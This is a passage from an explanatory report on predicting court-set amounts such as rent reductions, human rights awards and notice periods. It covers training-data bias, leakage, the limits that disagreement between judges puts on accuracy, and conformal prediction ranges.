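To find out how much of the error is of this kind, researchers need several judges' answers to the same case, as in the French child support experiment. The A.I.A.Co. team apparently had only one answer per case. They sent out 600 documents, received 557 answers and trained on 557 cases, and they describe the Pesaro document as having gone "to a Judge". If 60 of the 600 documents had been duplicates of others sent to a different judge, the 60 pairs of answers would have shown how far two judges differ on identical facts.

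Without such pairs, the result can be explained in two ways. The judges may have largely agreed and the model missed the pattern, in which case more data or a better model would help. Or the judges may have differed among themselves by about 10 points, in which case the model was already close to the best anyone could do. Three quite different models had similar errors, which could be because the judges' disagreement limited them all or because 557 cases were too few for any of them.

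The data also record every refusal as 0%, whatever the judge's reason. Italian judges disagree about whether they may cut a rent at the tenant's request at all, as the conflicting Rome rulings show. One judge might refuse because the tenant's loss was too small, and another because the law gives no such power. Suppose that, of four judges with similar cases, two think they have no power to reduce the rent and two cut it by 40%. A forest that averages these answers will predict 20%, which none of the four would have ordered. If the team had asked separately whether the tenant had a right to relief, it could have predicted first whether a judge would grant a cut, and then how much.

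The test also gives little evidence of how the model would do for judges outside the panel. Each panel member answered about 19 cases on average, and the team do not mention keeping each judge's answers together when they divided the data, so most test cases probably came from judges whose other answers were in the training data. Leaving out all of one judge's answers at a time would have given better evidence.

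Applying the model to real disputes is an even bigger step, because invented cases can differ systematically from those that reach a court, a problem known as *distribution shift*. Parton and colleagues expect their lawyers' knowledge of the field to "massively reduce" it, since the lawyers chose the features and decided how common each value should be. That is reasonable, but they report no test on real judgments, not even on the dozen they cite. The forest's error of 10.85 points was measured against a panel's answers to a questionnaire, so its error on actual rulings is unknown.

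### Reading real pleadings

The team regard the lack of a reading stage as the prototype's most severe limitation. They planned to build this stage with anonymised files from Italy's electronic system for civil cases, which was due to grow as the Ministry of Justice digitised about ten million case files from 2016 to 2026. The prototype's results suggested that the reading software would have to find fewer than ten facts in each case, because most of the 25 features had little influence on the forest's prediction. The three most influential were the tenant's loss of income, the amount of support and the monthly rent.

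Extracting a rent or a percentage from a document is much easier now than it was in 2022, because general-purpose language models can do it without special training. Contested facts are harder to handle. A tenant may plead a loss of 80% while the landlord admits only 50%, and the model accepts only one number. Software can report both figures, but only a judge can decide which is true. That decision often comes after the judge has seen accounts and heard witnesses, when much of the work in the case is done. Until then, a tool can at most offer a separate prediction for each side's version of the facts. This could still help in a negotiation by showing the parties how much of their disagreement about money comes from their disagreement about the loss.

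The reported error of 10.85 points applies only when all 21 features are correct, so errors in reading would add to it. If the software misread an 80% loss as 8%, its proposal could be badly wrong and still look as precise as any other.

### Whether exceptional events resist prediction

One of the paper's referees raised the more basic objection that courts adjust contracts because something exceptional has happened, whereas a predictive model relies on cases resembling one another. Parton and colleagues reply that the software only offers a fair solution for renegotiating a contract after an exceptional event, and isn't meant to predict the event itself. They add that they may explore the contradiction in later research.

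The reply deals with the easier version of the objection, that the model cannot foresee a pandemic, which it does not need to do. The harder version is that judges' answers about one emergency may be a poor guide to the next. Lockdowns were rare, but they put thousands of businesses in a similar position at once. A sudden rise in energy prices or the closure of a single bridge would affect tenants in more varied ways, and a feature like the loss of income during lockdown would have no exact equivalent.

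The A.I.A.Co. method can adapt quickly to new events and changes in the law, an advantage its designers do not emphasize. A model trained on past judgments can't be built until courts have decided enough cases, and by then many of the disputes will be over. A team that invents its cases can write new ones within weeks of an event and send them to judges immediately. It can also repeat the exercise when the law changes. After the Italian Supreme Court's June 2025 judgment on rent reductions, for example, judges given the same 600 documents might well choose "no reduction" more often than the panel did.

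The team writes that its results can be "easily transferred" to maintenance after divorce, compensation for damage and insolvency, but this is true only of the procedure, not the trained model. A maintenance tool would need its own features, its own invented families and several hundred new answers from judges, and the rent results don't show how large its errors would be.

### What became of the project

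The team presented their work at a conference in Brussels on 4 November 2022. COHUBICOL (2022), a research project on computational law, has published the conference programme and recordings. The team put a version of the prototype online in Italian and promised to release the code, models and training data. They reported that almost all the judges they had contacted were interested in trying the finished tool in their own courts.

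Further development depended on a second round of funding from the Ministry of University. Anonymous reviewers were still assessing the application on 10 December 2022, about nineteen months after the project passed the first selection. There seems to have been no later announcement of a grant, or any report of a working reading stage or a test in court. Parton and colleagues published a publisher's version of the paper in 2024. Its abstract describes the same framework for commercial rents and still presents maintenance and other civil disputes as possible future uses.

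## What past rulings contain and omit as training data

Most researchers who try to predict court decisions use real rulings, although the A.I.A.Co. team wrote its own cases. Real rulings show what judges ordered when someone would actually have to pay. But a dispute produces a ruling only if the parties fail to settle, and the published text contains only the facts that the judge chose to mention and the publisher left in. All these choices affect what a model trained on rulings learns.

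### Which disputes reach a judgment

George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued in 1984 that the disputes courts decide are not typical of disputes in general. In their model, as summarised in *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (Lera, Firouzi and colleagues, 2026), a dispute goes to trial when the two sides' estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning differ by enough to outweigh what settling would save them. Trial is most likely in close cases, where a small disagreement about the facts changes who wins.

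The invented tenant in Bari has a rent of €50,400 for nine months. In this example, judges refuse any cut to a tenant who lost less than half of his income, and otherwise cut the rent by half the percentage of income lost. A trial costs each side €3,000. The tenant expects the judge to find a loss ten percentage points above the true one, and the landlord expects a loss ten points below it.

| True loss of income | Cut the tenant expects | Cut the landlord expects | What happens |
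|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | €0 | €0 | The tenant makes no claim |
| 45% | €13,860 | €0 | Trial, and the judge refuses a cut |
| 55% | €16,380 | €0 | Trial, and the judge orders €13,860 |
| 80% | €22,680 | €17,640 | Settlement at about €20,160 |

With an 80% loss, the tenant expects to gain €19,680 from a trial after paying his costs, and the landlord expects to lose €20,640, including his own costs. Both would prefer a settlement anywhere between those amounts to a trial, so they settle at around 40% of the rent. With a 55% loss, the tenant expects to gain €13,380 after costs, but the landlord expects to win and will offer no more than the €3,000 he would spend on the trial.

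Under these assumptions, only tenants who lost between 40% and 60% of their income appear in judgments. Their cases show fairly well what threshold judges apply, but contain no information about a tenant who lost 80%. A random forest can't predict a cut larger than the largest in its training data. Here it would predict a cut of less than 30% for this tenant, when a judge would have ordered 40%, a difference of more than €5,000. An ordinary test would not reveal the problem, because the test cases would come from the same income-loss range.

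Other economists think settlements fail because one side has information the other lacks. If a landlord can't see his tenants' accounts and offers each a 25% cut, those with small losses will accept and those with large losses will sue. The judgments would then overrepresent large losses. A researcher who sees only the judgments can't easily tell which kind of selection produced them, and so doesn't know which way to correct the model.

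Lera and colleagues could examine selection more directly because they kept settlements in their data. In their sample of 102,721 civil cases filed in 12 American states between 1996 and 2022, plaintiffs won 22%, lost 44% and settled 34%. Dropping the settlements, as many studies do, would have raised the plaintiffs' success rate to 33%.

About a quarter of the filings whose outcomes were easiest to forecast came from cases that later settled. The share rose to more than half at low to intermediate uncertainty and fell to about a third among the hardest to forecast. Part of this pattern follows from how the researchers measured uncertainty. Still, it is plausible that very clear cases often end without a settlement, because a defendant with no defence doesn't appear or a judge dismisses a hopeless claim. A collection of judgments may therefore include too few disputes between the very clear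 and the very doubtful.

Even these data would not be enough for a model that proposes an amount. Lera and colleagues recorded that a case had settled, but not for how much. Parties often keep the sum confidential, and those who agree before anyone sues leave no court record. In rent disputes, the missing agreements would be the most useful to a mediator because they show what landlords and tenants accepted.

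A successful rule can also make the remaining judgments less typical of disputes in general. If the Dutch formula helped landlords and tenants with clear accounts to settle, the later Dutch judgments over-represent businesses with online sales, missing records or no normal year for comparison.

### Facts written by someone who knows the result

*The Law and NLP* (2023), a review of research on language processing in law, points out that judges typically write up the facts of a case with the outcome in mind. A judge who is about to refuse a rent cut, for example, has reason to describe the tenant's online sales at length and say little about the landlord's wealth. A model trained on such accounts can learn to predict the outcome from the judge's emphasis rather than from the facts, but no such account exists when a new dispute begins.

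This is a form of *leakage*, in which a model's input contains information that would not be available before the decision. The cruder form leaves the result in the text. Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan (2024), in *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications*, cite a 2023 review by Masha Medvedeva and Pauline McBride of 171 papers that claimed to predict court decisions. Only 12 (7%) actually did. Many of the others gave the model text from the final judgment, including the verdict it was supposed to predict. The models that did make predictions were much less accurate. Kapoor and colleagues also note that leakage affects hundreds of papers across the sciences, though they give no separate count for law.

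When the label is an amount, the rest of the ruling can still reveal it after the verdict is deleted. In the Moroccan restaurant's case, the Amsterdam judges added assumed takeaway sales to the turnover. A program that extracted the restaurant's turnover from the ruling could easily extract the corrected figure. A model could then come very close to the award, but only because the judges had already done the hard part of the calculation. Orders on costs can also reveal the result, since courts often make the loser pay.

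The remedy is to work from documents that existed before the decision. Lera and colleagues used 835,190 filings and orders, and made a new forecast each time a document entered the file. They left out the document that recorded the outcome and everything filed on or after its date, but kept interim rulings because the parties know about those while the case is still running. They compared a case only with similar ones that had ended before it began. They trained the model on the earliest 80% of cases and tested it on the latest 20%, because a lawyer would have to use it on cases newer than those it was trained on.

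Language models made this practical because they could answer a fixed set of questions about each filing and write a short summary. But they have also made leakage harder to rule out. A general-purpose model may have been trained on a published ruling, so a researcher who asks it to predict that ruling may be testing recall instead of prediction. The safest test uses decisions issued after the model's training ended. In a later opinion piece for Internet Policy Review, *Law is ready for AI, but is AI ready for law?*, Medvedeva writes that research on predicting judgments has "exploded" since large language models arrived, but that much of it still seems like a waste of resources to her.

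Pleadings are also flawed as training data, because each side states the facts that suit it. A model trained on them would have to learn how far judges usually believe a tenant who claims to have lost 80%. This is harder than applying a percentage to an established loss, but the parties face the same task when they negotiate. Training on pleadings also requires access to case files. The American researchers bought theirs from commercial providers of court records, whereas Italy's public database of civil rulings contains decisions but not pleadings.

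### What publication removes

Until December 2023, Italian lawyers could use a national archive to read the full text of civil decisions from the trial and appeal courts. The Ministry of Justice then closed the archive and opened the Banca Dati di Merito, or Judicial Decisions Database, in two versions. Judges can search the full texts, while everyone else gets texts from which AI software has removed or replaced identifying details, a process known as pseudonymisation (Contini, 2026, *Governare l'IA nella giustizia italiana*). The ministry applied pseudonymisation to every decision, though the privacy code requires it only in certain cases.

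The software removed dates and references to earlier rulings, and did not name the parties consistently. Contini says the resulting texts are often indecipherable. These losses are serious for a model of rent cuts. Without dates, it may be impossible to tell whether a shop closed for two months or eight. If the labels for a landlord, tenant and subtenant change within a ruling, a program may attribute the loss of income to the wrong party. Without the citations, a researcher can't see whether a judge who refused a rent cut was following the earlier rulings that courts have no power to order one.

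The judges' names stayed in, however. A researcher could therefore train a model on some judges and test it on others.

Two law professors, Mondini and Rescigno, challenged the new system. On 17 April 2025 the regional administrative court for Lazio held, in judgment no. 7625, that blanket anonymisation was unlawful. Under the privacy code, the court that hears a case, not the ministry, decides what to conceal. The judges also found the ministry's policy contradictory because it gave private publishers the full texts. Since July 2024, members of the Italian publishers' association could download them for a modest fee, provided they published only pseudonymised versions.

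In *Ia, banche dati giurisprudenziali, anonimizzazione e tutela del dato*, Iannone, a judge at the Naples court of appeal, reads the judgment as a ban on automatic redaction, not all redaction. She stresses that a lawyer who can't understand the facts of a precedent can't tell whether a new case resembles it. A model also needs those facts to compare cases, because it has nothing else to go on. But she warns that deleting names often fails to protect anyone, because the facts may still identify the people involved. The details that make a case useful for training are often the ones that identify the parties. For example, a ruling about the only bowling alley in a small town would identify them even if the ministry removed every name.

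The ministry settled with the professors by letting them download the full texts, and it opened the publishers' arrangement to companies outside the association. The public version has changed little beyond growing to about ten million decisions. Only about 3,500 of these have abstracts, all from three court districts. The public version omits family cases and those involving children, so a team could not use it as a starting point for predicting maintenance awards. For rents, a legal publisher now has better material than a university department or a tenant's lawyer relying on the public site.

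### When old awards mislead

Even a complete set of rulings can go out of date. German and Italian rulings that cut rents because of the pandemic did so when higher courts ruled on the issue. Kapoor and colleagues also list new judges and new legislation among the reasons decisions change over time.

Economic conditions also change what the figures mean. If prices have risen by a fifth since a court awarded €10,000 for an injury, the equivalent award today would be €12,000. A researcher can correct for that with a price index, and a rent cut expressed as a percentage needs no correction. But a price index can't correct for the end of the pandemic support schemes. In the pandemic cases, a tenant without support was often one that had failed to qualify, perhaps because its losses were too small. In a later energy crisis with no support scheme, every tenant would be without support, and the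 model would treat them all like the tenants that had failed to qualify.

More data may not help. Courts in over half of US states use the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend before trial. Its developers had 1.5 million cases from across the country. According to Kapoor and colleagues, the rate of violent reoffending in Cook County, Illinois, was a tenth of the rate in those data. A team that learns from recent local rulings avoids some of this mismatch but has fewer rulings to learn from. The French state had this problem when it tried to build a model of injury awards.

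### DataJust

In March 2017 the French Ministry of Justice published a plan to reform civil liability. One aim was to make compensation for injuries more uniform, because the amounts varied widely (Deleris, 2020, *Datajust*). The ministry wanted a free, non-binding official scale and decided to derive it from court rulings.

*Décret n° 2020-356 du 27 mars 2020* gave the project, DataJust, its legal basis. For two years, the ministry could process personal data from rulings to develop an algorithm for evaluating public policy on liability, producing the scale, helping victims and insurers settle, and informing judges. It could use only appeal decisions in injury cases from 2017 to 2019. The courts removed the parties' names before sending the texts, but the ministry could still record dates of birth, places of residence, medical histories, earnings and criminal convictions. The decree excluded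 the usual rights to be informed about such processing and to object to it.

One aim of the algorithm was to encourage settlements, but all its data came from appeal rulings. The offers it was to record had therefore all failed, and the database would not have included the sums that victims and insurers had agreed on.

The decree appeared in the first weeks of the lockdown and drew strong criticism, including from lawyers. In a reply in the Assemblée nationale, the ministry described the aim more modestly, as finding out whether a scale for non-financial harm such as pain was possible. La Quadrature du Net (2021), a digital rights association, asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to annul the decree, arguing among other things that it had no definite and explicit purpose. The ministry defended the purpose and the amount of data in a brief of 7 December 2021. La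 Quadrature du Net replied before the hearing on 17 December, and the court rejected the challenge on 30 December.

Two weeks later the ministry abandoned the project anyway. The trade publication ActuIA, citing a report in Acteurs Publics, dates the decision to 13 January 2022, about ten weeks before the two years ran out. In the written question *Justice prédictive DataJust*, the member of parliament Hetzel (2022) asked about the reasons for the decision, the cost and the fate of the data. The question lapsed without an answer when the parliamentary term ended on 21 June 2022.

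On the same day, the ministry's civil law department, the Direction des affaires civiles et du sceau, presented its own review, *DataJust* (2022), to specialists in injury law and gave technical reasons. A team that included six lawyers and a data scientist had tried to extract the injuries, claims, offers and awards from each ruling. Some rulings omitted the victim's date of birth or the date the injury stabilised. Others lacked the medical ratings for certain kinds of harm. Some compensated kinds of harm that the standard French list doesn't include.

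The awards could also mislead a model. Suppose three people suffer identical injuries worth €100,000. The first receives the whole sum. The second was 30% to blame for the accident and receives €70,000. The third lost a 40% chance of recovery through a doctor's mistake and receives €40,000. A model that takes the final figures as labels would learn three different values for the same injury. The team worked out by hand what the victim would have received without the deduction, and put such rulings in a separate category for the time being. Dutch rent rulings would need the same treatment, because a small rent reduction may result from a small loss, generous state support or a tenant that withheld its accounts.

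The department concluded that the work still needed a great deal of human supervision. Each ruling contained very many relevant facts, and the number of rulings was limited. The department could not guarantee fully reliable results with the techniques of the time. The litigation does not seem to have ended the project, since none of these reasons is legal and the state had just won its case.

Today's language models could do much of the reading that occupied the six lawyers, but they could not supply a date of birth the court had left out or produce more appeal rulings from those three years. The ministry has not returned to the idea. A later report on the ministry's AI strategy, available from the government site Vie publique, advises it to stay out of predictive justice except to show the limits of such tools and counter their harmful effects.

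In Brescia, judges and the local university read the rulings of the city's courts in some areas of employment law, worked out how those courts usually decide, and put the results online for lawyers and the public. Contini describes this as the only predictive justice service online in Italy, and it uses no AI.

### What invented cases solve

A team that invents its cases avoids several of these problems. It can ask judges about a tenant who lost 80% of his income, even though such a tenant would always have settled in the example above. No verdict can leak into the facts, because the team writes the facts before any judge sees them, and nobody has to redact them. The judges apply the law as it stands on the day they answer.

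A model trained on invented cases still needs a definite figure for the tenant's loss, which the parties often lack before the judgment. This problem resembles leakage, but it arises when the model is used rather than during training. Judges' answers to the invented cases also show only what judges would order, so they can't replace the missing data on confidential settlements. To get that data, researchers would need mediators to share the agreed figures, with the parties' consent.

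Real rulings are still needed to check whether judges decide cases the way they say they would in a questionnaire. A team could train its model on invented cases and then test it on a few dozen real ones, taking the facts from the pleadings and the reduction from the judgment. If the model did well, that would be good evidence that it works for the kinds of dispute that reach a judge. There would be few rulings to test it on for tenants whose losses are so clear that the landlord would normally settle.

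## How accurately court-set amounts can be predicted

The European Court of Human Rights sets compensation in much the same way as an Italian judge sets a rent cut. When it finds that a state has violated someone's rights, it can order the state to pay for distress, humiliation and similar harm. It has no published scale for these awards and decides them on an equitable basis. *How Much is a Human Right Worth?* (Pu, Gonzalez-Salzberg and colleagues, 2026) turns 14,575 of the Court's judgments into a benchmark for comparing models. Among large tests on real rulings, this benchmark comes closest to the problem of predicting a rent cut.

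### Human rights awards

Pu and colleagues trained the models on judgments up to July 2019, tuned them on judgments from the next two and a half years, and tested them on 2,897 later judgments, the last from March 2026. They gave the models the facts of the case, the rights violated, the country and some economic data. To prevent leakage, they withheld the applicant's claim, the Court's reasons for the award and the order to pay. The facts still came from the judgment, so whoever wrote them knew the result.

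Always guessing €3,200, the median award in the training data, gave an average error of €11,006. The best model, CatBoost, had an average error of €9,881, only 10.2% lower. CatBoost works from a table of features and builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The A.I.A.Co. forest may have improved on its baseline by more, but its task was easier in one respect, because a rent cut can't exceed 100%, whereas the awards in the Strasbourg test ranged from nothing to €1,623,500.

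The table shows the average error of five models in euros, for all test cases together and grouped by the size of the Court's award. BGE-M3 finds the 20 earlier judgments with the most similar facts and predicts the median of their awards. ModernBERT is a small language model that the researchers trained on the awards. The last two are general-purpose language models, one that followed step-by-step instructions and one that worked as an agent and could look up legal rules and earlier cases.

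| Model | All cases | No award | Up to €10,000 | €10,000–50,000 | Above €50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 9,881 | 3,089 | 2,401 | 15,486 | 125,816 |
| ModernBERT | 10,074 | 3,367 | 2,484 | 15,722 | 126,386 |
| BGE-M3 | 10,226 | 2,858 | 2,567 | 16,010 | 132,087 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, step by step | 10,782 | 6,597 | 3,713 | 13,404 | 113,482 |
| MiniMax-M2.7, agent | 16,571 | 21,977 | 6,345 | 13,121 | 102,854 |

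The Court awarded nothing in 953 of the test cases, so the error in those cases is the whole amount the model proposed. The MiniMax agent proposed an average of almost €22,000 in them, which accounts for 44% of its total error. The facts of a case seldom show that the award will be zero. In 58% of the zero awards in the whole collection, the Court held that its finding of a violation was sufficient satisfaction. In another 36%, the applicant had not asked for this kind of compensation, and an account of someone's detention does not show whether their lawyer later filed a claim. Zero awards had also become more common, rising from 22% of the training cases to 33% of the test cases.

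CatBoost's largest errors were on high awards. The 118 test cases (4%) with awards above €50,000 produced just over half of its total error. On the other cases, its average error was about €5,000. High awards are also rare in the training data, and many cases involve groups of applicants who receive a single sum. Qwen3.5-Plus, a larger model in the Qwen family, sometimes multiplied an individual award by the number of applicants. In a case with 195 applicants, it predicted €1.5 million, but the Court had awarded €7,500. That one mistake adds about €515 to the model's average error over the 2,897 test cases.

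Very high awards are less of a problem for predicting rent cuts, which are percentages, but zeros cause the same problem. Pu and colleagues suggest predicting first whether the Court will award anything and then how much. This would have been difficult with the information they allowed, but a tool for rent disputes could at least use what the tenant had asked for.

### What the language models could and could not do

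The researchers also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-OSS-20B, and Qwen3.5-27B. More advanced models and agents did not consistently beat simpler ones. Qwen3.5-9B, the smallest of the Qwen models, did best among the general-purpose language models, and the difference between it and the median guess could be due to chance. GPT-5.4 had an average error of €25,438 with a plain request and €16,266 with step-by-step instructions. Each of these results comes from a single run. Stronger models released since then may well avoid mistakes like the one with the 195 applicants, but they would still lack the information about claims.

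The ranking also depends on the measure of accuracy. Based on the counts that Pu and colleagues report, GPT-5.4 with a plain request came within 50% of the actual amount in more than half of the cases where the Court awarded money, compared with about a fifth for CatBoost. CatBoost learned from zeros and positive awards together, so it probably tends to predict a low amount between them. This keeps its average error down but makes its predictions too low for most people who receive money. A mediator who already knows that some payment is due might prefer GPT-5.4's figures, despite its much larger average error.

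In a separate experiment, Pu and colleagues gave two agents the applicants' claims and the Court's reasons for the award, but not the award itself. The average error fell by about half, to roughly €8,800, and the agents identified nearly every case in which the Court awarded nothing. But Qwen3.5-Plus, one of the two agents, was still off by more than 50% in a third of all cases. The amount therefore remains hard to predict even when a model can identify whether the Court will award any money.

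A tool for the parties could use the claims, which are available before the decision, but not the Court's reasons. The experiment added both at once, so it doesn't show how much the claims alone would help. Other research suggests they could help a lot. *Predicting Court Decisions for Alimony* (2020), on French divorce cases, reports that the amounts the two spouses proposed almost perfectly explained what the court ordered. *What Is Stressful About Medical Liability?* found that in cases of fatal medical negligence, the sum claimed explained about 59% of the variation in damages, although courts awarded on average only 18% of the sum claimed. That sample seems to have been very small, and families with stronger cases may claim more. A prediction based on both sides' figures also comes too late to help either side choose its own figure.

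### Forecasting who wins

Lera and colleagues predicted whether the plaintiff in an American civil case would win, lose or settle, but they did not predict amounts. For a landlord and tenant, such a forecast might show whether a court was likely to grant any rent reduction, but not whether the reduction would be 10% or 40%.

The model made a new forecast after each document in a case, and 61% of its forecasts on the later cases were correct. Always predicting a settlement, the most common outcome among the test documents, would have been right 45% of the time. The model was much more reliable when it gave a win or a loss a probability above 90%. Those forecasts were right 97% of the time for wins and 95% for losses, but the model made them for only about one document in twenty. When it rated the plaintiff's chances as middling, it was right about half the time.

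Extra information made little difference to the model's accuracy overall. A version that used only basic facts, such as the area of law, the type of parties and the stage of the case, was correct 58% of the time. Adding the text of the filings, the results of similar cases, and the records of the judges and law firms raised accuracy by three percentage points.

Most of this gain was in cases that were already fairly clear. Lera and colleagues sorted the test documents into fifteen groups by how uncertain the forecast was. In the clearest group, the two versions disagreed on 3% of documents, and the full version was right in 90% of those disagreements. In the most uncertain group, they disagreed on 45%, and the full version was no better than the basic one. Among cases of the same length, forecasts were about as uncertain late in the case, when more filings were available, as at the start.

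Injury and other tort cases were the easiest to predict. Disputes over property and real estate were among the hardest, and cases between companies were harder than cases between individuals. Commercial lease disputes often involve both real estate and companies. The hard cases may be ones the law doesn't settle, or they may depend on evidence and private information that never reach the court file. The data can't show which explanation is right, but either way, a tool of this kind would be least useful to the parties who most need help.

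*Forecasting the outcomes of construction contract disputes using machine learning techniques* (Un, Erdis and colleagues, 2024) is an earlier study that dealt more directly with contracts. It compared five methods on arbitration cases from Türkiye, using features such as delays by the contractor, penalties and price adjustments. The best method was a support vector machine, which looks for a boundary between outcomes. It predicted 71.65% of outcomes correctly but, again, did not predict sums of money. That figure can't be compared directly with the 61% from the American cases, because accuracy depends partly on how common each outcome is. If 70% of the arbitrations had ended the same way, always predicting that result would have been almost as accurate.

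### Notice periods in Canada

Predictions of amounts have been more successful in Canadian employment law. When an employer dismisses someone without enough notice, a court decides how many months' notice would have been reasonable, and the employee receives pay for that period. Since the 1960 case *Bardal*, judges have considered the employee's length of service, age and type of job, and how easily they could find similar work.

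Dahan, Touboul and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Employment Notice Period with Machine Learning*, collected 1,391 employment notice cases. The median award was ten months, and half of the awards were within 5.15 months of it. They fitted a formula based only on length of service, which gave a little over five months' notice plus about half a month for each year worked. On cases not used to fit it, half of its predictions were within 2.36 months of the award. Adding age, qualifications and the other factors reduced this median error to 2.05 months. A random forest reached 1.93 months and a single decision tree 1.89. Neural networks did much worse, with errors above five months, because there were too few cases to train them.

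One fact therefore accounted for most of the accuracy, and anyone can apply the formula by hand. Rent cuts may not be as simple to predict, but this result is a good reason to try predicting them from the tenant's loss of income alone before building a more complex model.

Lam and Dahan's group had annotated 850 cases by hand for earlier work. In *The Gap Between Deep Learning and Law* (2020), Lam and Dahan instead gave written summaries of cases to RoBERTa, a language model of the period, and 69% of its predictions were within two months of the award. Today's models process text far better, but that would improve the predictions only if the summaries contained facts missing from the hand-annotated features.

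Dahan and colleagues think judges' discretion is the main obstacle to accurate prediction. They looked at groups of non-managerial employees aged 40 to 50 with similar qualifications and length of service. Awards within a group still typically differed from the group's median by 2.43 months, about as much as the simple formula's error.

However, variation among similar cases overstates how much judges disagree, because similar cases are not identical. The researchers read the 123 cases in which their model was wrong by at least four months, and found that the judges had explained the unusual awards. In two of these cases, the model lacked a fact that mattered. One salesman received 24 months' notice after four years' work, when the formula would give about seven. His employer had persuaded him to leave a senior job of 21 years by promising a promotion that never came. An 88-year-old who had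 worked as a ritual slaughterer for 30 years received two months instead of about 20, partly because he had said he would retire soon.

### How disagreement between judges limits accuracy

Judges disagree in the strict sense when they choose different amounts on identical facts. For example, two judges might be equally likely to hear a case, where one would cut the rent by 10% and the other by 30%. Any prediction from 10% to 30% would then have an average error of 10 percentage points, and more training data couldn't reduce it.

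The lowest average error a model can reach on a given set of facts is the average distance of the judges' figures from their median. This limit is always between half the average gap between two judges' answers to the same case and the full gap. For example, if pairs of A.I.A.Co. judges had differed by 15 points on average, no model could have had an average error below 7.5 points on those cases, and the forest's 10.85 would look quite good.

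In the French child support experiment, awards made without a guideline typically differed from the average for their case by about €32 a month. If the awards roughly followed a bell curve, even a perfect model would have an average error of about €26, or 18% of the average award. With the guideline that Bourreau-Dubois and colleagues tested, this minimum error would fall to about €23. A guideline can therefore make awards more predictable than a better model alone could, because it changes what judges decide.

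A model could get below the limit if its inputs included the judge who would hear the case. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. The same magistrate decided similar cases the same way 76% of the time, compared with about 55% for two different magistrates. After the researchers set aside the decisions that no simple rule could explain, a small decision tree for each magistrate reproduced between 75% and 100% of the rest. A tree trained on one magistrate's decisions did much worse on another's.

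These were yes-or-no decisions in criminal cases, and some of the apparent inconsistency again came from missing facts. The team checked a sample of the unexplained decisions by hand and found that all of them involved data errors, charges from outside the county, or details the magistrate had mentioned that were not in the database.

By contrast, Lera and colleagues found that information about the judge added little to their forecasts. But they described judges mainly by experience and by how often plaintiffs had won before them, which may be too crude to capture how a judge treats particular facts. Many of the cases also settled, so no judge decided the outcome. It is still unclear whether information about the judge helps predict amounts like rent cuts. If one judge would cut the rent by 10% and another by 30% on the same facts, a tool that proposed those figures would be more accurate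 than one that proposed 20% for both, but its advice would also repeat the unequal treatment.

### Giving a range

Pu and colleagues point out that several awards may be legally defensible on the same facts, but average error treats any difference from the actual award as a mistake. They recommend that future tests also use ranges. A range would help the parties too, because a single figure doesn't show how far off it may be.

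In the Canadian study, the full formula, rounded towards common periods such as 12 months, was within two months of the award half the time and within 3.6 months three quarters of the time. For a predicted notice period of ten months, a tool could therefore report that about half of such awards fall between 8 and 12 months, and about three quarters between 6.4 and 13.6. Ranges based on CatBoost's errors on the human rights awards would be much less helpful. Half of the awards were within €2,315 of its prediction, but a range containing 95% of them would have to extend almost €38,000 in each direction. The median award was only €6,500 in cases where the Court awarded anything, so the range would at least warn applicants not to rely on the single figure.

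A standard way to build such ranges is *conformal prediction*, which uses the model's errors on cases it has not learned from. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) applies a version of it to the scores that language models give when they grade text. For a rent cut it could work like this:

1. Apply the model to nine decided cases that were not in its training data, and list the errors in order. Suppose they are 1, 2, 4, 5, 7, 9, 12, 16 and 25 percentage points.
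2. Choose how often the range should contain the judge's figure, say 80% of the time. Counting the new case there are ten cases, and 80% of ten is eight, so take the eighth smallest error, which is 16 points.
3. Add this to the model's proposal and subtract it. If the model proposes 25%, the range is 9% to 41%.

The method works because the new case's error is equally likely to hold any of the ten ranks, so it has an 80% chance of being among the eight smallest. This holds for any model, but only if the new case comes from the same source as the other nine. *Optimal Conformal Prediction for Small Areas* (2022) calls this condition exchangeability, meaning that the order of the cases makes no difference. The A.I.A.Co. team already has 557 errors from its cross-validation, and the 447th smallest would give a range that contained roughly 80% of the panel's answers.

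This simple version gives every case a range of the same width, although some cases are harder to predict than others. A model can instead predict the low and high ends directly, for example the figures that 10% and 90% of awards would fall below, using a method such as *quantile regression*. The ends can then be adjusted in the same way, using errors on cases set aside. *Quantifying Social Inflation in Liability Insurance with Advanced Statistical Methods* (2026) uses quantile regression to model the median of American court awards, because a few very large awards would distort an average.

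A range can still mislead when judges divide into two groups. In the example of the two judges, a range of 10% to 30% includes 20%, which neither would order, so reporting the two figures separately would be more accurate. *Conformal Prediction using Conditional Histograms* (2021) notes that a prediction with such gaps may suit some problems better but is easier to misunderstand.

The range also describes what the next judge may decide, not what judges would award on average. The average is harder to estimate, though it may seem a better guide to a fair amount. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) proves that when no two cases are alike, a range guaranteed to contain the average can't shrink to a single point without further assumptions, however many rulings there are. Giving the same case to several judges avoids this problem.

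### Checking that a range is honest

The obvious check is to count how many later decisions fall inside the predicted ranges. If a developer promises that the ranges will contain 80% of decisions, they should contain about 80 of the next 100. Chance alone could easily make the count 72 or 88, but 60 would mean that the ranges were too narrow.

The developer should also report how wide the ranges are because, as *ConfEviSurrogate* (2025) points out, anyone can reach high coverage by widening them. For example, a range of 0% to 100% contains every possible rent cut but doesn't help anyone estimate the one a court will set.

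Predicted ranges can contain the judge's figure as often as promised overall and still fail for one group of tenants. Suppose that 80 of 100 tenants lost little income and the judge's figure was inside the range for all of them, while the other 20 lost nearly everything and the figure was always outside it. Overall coverage would be exactly the promised 80%, but the ranges would be useless to the tenants with the most at stake. *Regression Trees for Fast and Adaptive Prediction Intervals* (2024) explains that, with limited data and no further assumptions, no method can guarantee the right coverage for every individual kind of case while keeping the ranges reasonably short. Developers can still check coverage separately for a few large groups, such as tenants with small and large losses, or private and corporate landlords.

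*Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction* (2026) argues that coverage and width together are not enough to judge a method. For instance, a tool could give one tenant in ten, chosen at random, a range so narrow that it was almost always wrong, and compensate with slightly wider ranges for everyone else. Its overall coverage could still be 80% and its average width could look good. An auditor would have to look at individual ranges to notice that some were useless.

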